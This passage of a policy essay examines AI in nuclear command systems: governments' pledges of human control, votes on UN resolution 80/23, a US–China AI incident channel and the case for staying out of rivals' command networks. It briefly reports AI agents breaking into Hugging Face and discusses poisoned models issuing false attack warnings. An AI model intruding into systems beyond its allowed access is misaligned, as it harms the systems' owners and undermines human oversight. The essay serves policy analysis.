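Human judgement can catch far more errors than formal approval. Suppose a model gives a false warning of an attack once in every 1,000 unusual events. If officers study the sensor data themselves and catch nine in ten of these errors, they miss one in every 10,000 events. If they see only the model's summary and catch one in ten, they miss nine. A government using either procedure could truthfully say that a human had checked every warning.

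A government can at least measure this in its own forces. It could include 20 false warnings in an exercise, without telling the crew which they were, and count how many the crew rejected. Rejecting 18 would clearly show that the crew was doing more than approving the model's advice, but rejecting only two would not. Crews may be more sceptical in an exercise than in a real emergency, and a government could invent the results it showed a rival. But its own leaders would learn from the exercise whether the human control they had promised existed.

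## What nuclear-armed governments have been willing to accept

No nuclear-armed government appears to have publicly promised to stay out of a rival's NC3. Seven of the nine have instead endorsed a principle about their own weapons, which is that people must keep control of any decision to use them, even as armed forces adopt AI. Since September 2026 the United States and China have also agreed on a channel for AI emergencies, and they and Russia have promised to talk about nuclear risks. None of these steps limits cyber operations, but they show fairly well what governments will sign and what they avoid.

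### What Biden and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement covers only that decision, not the use of AI in warning, planning or sending the order. A president's decision to launch would therefore be consistent with the statement even if it were based on a false warning of an attack produced by a poisoned AI model.

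The two leaders did not define human control or offer any way to check it. They also left both countries free to hack each other's warning centres, with or without AI.

The United States, Britain and France told the 2022 Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing" covers warning and analysis, where the United States will probably use AI first. But the wording leaves each government to decide which actions are critical.

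The Trump administration has kept this policy. In its report to the 2026 Review Conference, it promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases, both when informing the President's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons and when carrying them out. Congress has endorsed a narrower version, which requires "positive human actions" only in carrying out the President's decisions.

France and Russia also reported to the 2026 conference. France recalled its 2022 commitment, and Russia declared that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its top leaders. Russia's wording is looser than the American wording, because people could play a decisive role in a system that automated most of the other steps. In the passages that the Arms Control Association quotes or describes, all three governments wrote about controlling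 their own weapons, not about interfering with anyone else's. As of July 2026, the major nuclear-armed states were not holding talks on how to put the principle into practice.

### A resolution without a single nuclear-armed supporter

In 2025 Mexico tried to turn these separate statements into a common demand. It began consultations in July and introduced a draft resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Mexico assured the other delegations that the text would create no new body and cost nothing, according to the UN transcript *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

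The text, published as the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has four operative paragraphs. In them, the Assembly:

1. demands that human control and oversight continue over nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI;
2. urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming this, and confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons";
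3. stresses the need for common understandings and confidence-building measures;
4. puts the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

The first paragraph goes well beyond the Biden–Xi sentence because it covers the whole command system. But the Assembly cannot bind states on such matters, even when it uses the word "demands". The second paragraph refers to "nuclear-weapon States", which in the NPT means the five recognised powers, so Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the Assembly was not addressing them. India could argue the same, although it described itself to the committee as a responsible nuclear weapon state.

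No operative paragraph calls on states to stay out of each other's NC3. The word "intrusion" appears once, in the preamble, where the UN General Assembly lists it with malfunction among the "inherent technical limitations" of AI systems. This wording treats an intrusion as a weakness of the system and doesn't mention the government that might have ordered it.

Even that paragraph had less support than the resolution as a whole. In a separate vote, 104 states supported it, 7 opposed it and 47 abstained, according to *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a record kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The paragraph also warns of hallucinations and bias, so the objections may have had little to do with intrusion. Switzerland, which voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph in committee, thought the wording confused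 general digital risks with those specific to AI (United Nations, transcript of *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The criticism is fair, because a hacker can also break into a warning system that contains no AI.

The Assembly adopted the whole resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* reports how the nuclear-armed states voted. Six opposed it and three abstained, even though most of them had already endorsed the principle behind it:

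| Government | Position on human control | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the President's decisions (2026) | Against |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever its use of AI (2022) | Against |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing a decision (2022, recalled in 2026) | Against |
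| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a decisive role (2026) | Against |
| Israel | No statement in the Arms Control Association's survey | Against |
| North Korea | No statement in the Arms Control Association's survey | Against |
| China | Human control over the decision (2024); relevant weapons systems under human control (2025) | Abstained |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons will remain under human control (2026) | Abstained |
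| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control" over decisions and urges other nuclear-armed states to endorse it | Abstained |

### The reasons they gave

The United States, Britain and France explained their opposition jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025). They objected that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control. The preamble does mention benefits, but mainly for verifying and advancing disarmament. The three governments probably wanted it to recognise that AI could improve nuclear command itself.

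This objection does not fully explain a vote against the resolution. Australia and Japan, both American allies, also wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, but Australia voted for it and Japan abstained. The resolution's demand for human control is also not obviously much stricter than what the United States, Britain and France had already promised.

The American vote also reflects a wider policy. In the same session the United States opposed a resolution on military AI in general, after supporting a similar one the year before. Bjertén and Varella (2025) report in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* that its delegation warned of "a global governance regime" for a critical technology. France and Britain were not among the five states that voted against the resolution in committee. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of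 AI* links the American votes to President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence". If that is right, Washington would probably resist almost any UN text on AI in nuclear command, however mild.

Russia gave the fullest reasons. Before the committee vote, it said that separating AI in nuclear systems from strategic stability as a whole was counterproductive, and that such discussions should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons. It also called the resolution premature because governments did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant. It argued that without shared definitions, each state would interpret a commitment in its own way.

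That last objection is serious, since the statements in the table already use "human control" to mean different things. But Russia has not made it easier to agree on definitions. In December 2024 it opposed using "meaningful human control" and several similar terms in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. Pakistan uses the phrase "meaningful human control", and Jiang's proposals for the United States and China depend on defining it. A statement that all nine governments could sign would probably have to avoid the phrase and use wording closer to India's, which is plainer.

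India told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons. It abstained because the subject was complex and states lacked a common understanding of the main concepts. It also thought AI might improve NC3 and did not want the Assembly to stigmatise a whole technology. China abstained even though the preamble takes note of Xi's statement with Biden. Reaching Critical Will lists no explanation of this vote from Israel or North Korea.

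Mexico had softened its draft during the consultations. Egypt, which voted in favour, regretted that the text had become much less ambitious and that the nuclear-weapon states had still not supported it. The concessions may have won votes from other states, but they won none from nuclear-armed states.

The dispute seems to have been more about who may demand human control than about human control itself. Nuclear-armed governments accept limits that they word and interpret themselves, but they are much more reluctant to let other UN members set those limits or ask for reports on them. In a separate Assembly vote, eight states opposed even discussing the subject again the following year. A rule against cyber operations on NC3 would be more sensitive, so it would probably have to come from the nuclear-armed states themselves.

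### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China have made more progress with each other. In September 2026, at the end of a three-day summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). They also promised the memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces but did not sign it at the summit.

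Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that Washington expected the AI talks to lead the US and China to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two governments would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent expected Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, to advance this dialogue. News accounts of that meeting describe the leaders' talks but don't mention a session of the AI dialogue, so it is unclear whether one took place.

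The channel could be useful to a nuclear command. If an American AI agent searching one network for weaknesses strayed into a Chinese warning centre, Washington could tell Beijing that the intrusion was unauthorised and explain how to recognise the agent's activity. Such an accident is no longer purely hypothetical, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

But the agreement, as reported, has large gaps. It does not define a serious incident, set a deadline for replying, or make clear whether it covers military systems. It does not require either government to keep its agents away from the other's NC3. A government that found malware of unknown origin might not know whether to use the AI channel or the military one. The two channels would work better if the same people could receive messages from both.

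Trump also would not accept limits on American AI development. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him saying the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He opposed opening up American technology to China because he believed the United States was at least a year ahead. An alert channel is compatible with that position because it does not require either side to slow down or reveal how its models work.

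### What three leaders promised in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held an unprecedented three-way meeting in Shenzhen. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date. The declaration did not limit any weapons. Putin acknowledged afterwards that its goals were not ambitious and said nobody would be forced to comply.

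The five recognised nuclear powers had already jointly issued the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, a few weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, during which Moscow repeatedly hinted at nuclear use. The promise of talks is more interesting because China has long resisted formal nuclear negotiations with the United States and Russia. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the other two, a gap that gives Beijing less reason to accept limits.

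A rule on NC3 would avoid this objection because it would not limit the number of warheads. China could discuss it without accepting a ceiling on its arsenal, and so could Russia and the United States, whose arsenals have had no treaty limits since New START expired in February. A dialogue on "nuclear risks" could cover cyber operations, but the reported text does not mention them. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association thought the summit could at best start a process eventually leading to sustained talks.

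Trump and Xi also met separately that day. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. First he said that humans should always be involved in any military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

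The first version would apply to small decisions, such as whether an air defence system fires at a drone, while the second would apply only to the start of a major operation. A nuclear strike is a major operation, so the second version covers roughly what Biden and Xi had already affirmed and extends it to large conventional attacks. But the understanding comes from Bessent's account and does not appear in the leaders' written statements. Nobody outside the two governments can tell which version Xi accepted, or whether he would describe it the same way.

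It is also unclear what the understanding's main term covers. The White House said in September that Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and Bessent used that term when he described the understanding. Trump evidently means AI in general. Taken literally, though, the term would exclude a modest model that sorts satellite images in a warning centre, which is the kind of AI most likely to mislead a president.

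The understanding would do little to restrain intruders. An intelligence agency that placed software in a Chinese command network would probably not consider that a major military operation. If the armed forces later used the software to block a launch order, that might qualify as one, but the understanding would still allow it if a person was involved. Sisson's proposal on AI-enabled cyberattacks has the same limit, although it at least names NC3. In the same interview, Bessent called for the United States to keep its lead in AI as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He apparently saw no conflict between the understanding and continued competition in cyberspace.

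### Why staying out costs more than staying in charge

Governments have repeatedly promised human control but avoided promising to stay out of other states' NC3, although outsiders cannot properly verify the first promise and could not verify the second either. Verification therefore cannot be the only obstacle to a non-interference pledge. The two promises also differ greatly in what governments must give up to keep them.

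A leader who promises to keep the nuclear decision in human hands gives up very little, since few leaders want a machine to make it. Depending on its wording, the promise can still allow AI in warning, planning and maintenance. Keeping the promise also makes sense whatever a rival does. If China automated its launch decisions, the United States would be in more danger, but automating its own would not reduce that danger.

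A government that promises to stay out of a rival's network gives up intelligence and perhaps the ability to delay a nuclear attack. It loses these as soon as it withdraws, but it benefits only if the promise persuades the rival to withdraw too, and it may never be able to confirm that the rival has done so.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values being free of a rival's intruders at 10 points and its own access to the rival's NC3 at 6. The pledge would be worth making only if it raised the chance that the rival stayed out by more than 60 percentage points. If the access were worth only 1 point, that threshold would fall to 10 percentage points. This fits the split between the Chinese and American participants in the Carnegie–Shanghai study.

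NTI's case for the pledge is in effect that governments overvalue this access, because an intruder also risks starting a war by mistake. If that risk reduced the value of the access by 3 points, the access would be worth only 3 overall, and the pledge would have to raise the chance of restraint by just 30 percentage points. If the risk reduced it by more than 6, the government should withdraw even if its rival did not. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the access is worth, which outsiders cannot judge well because the information needed to settle it is secret.

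However, a government would find its promise of human control much harder to keep if it feared an attack on its NC3, because it might then want to automate the launch, as some of the vulnerable teams in the wargame did. A state that wants its rival's leaders to stay in charge of their weapons therefore has a reason to keep its own hackers out of the rival's command network.
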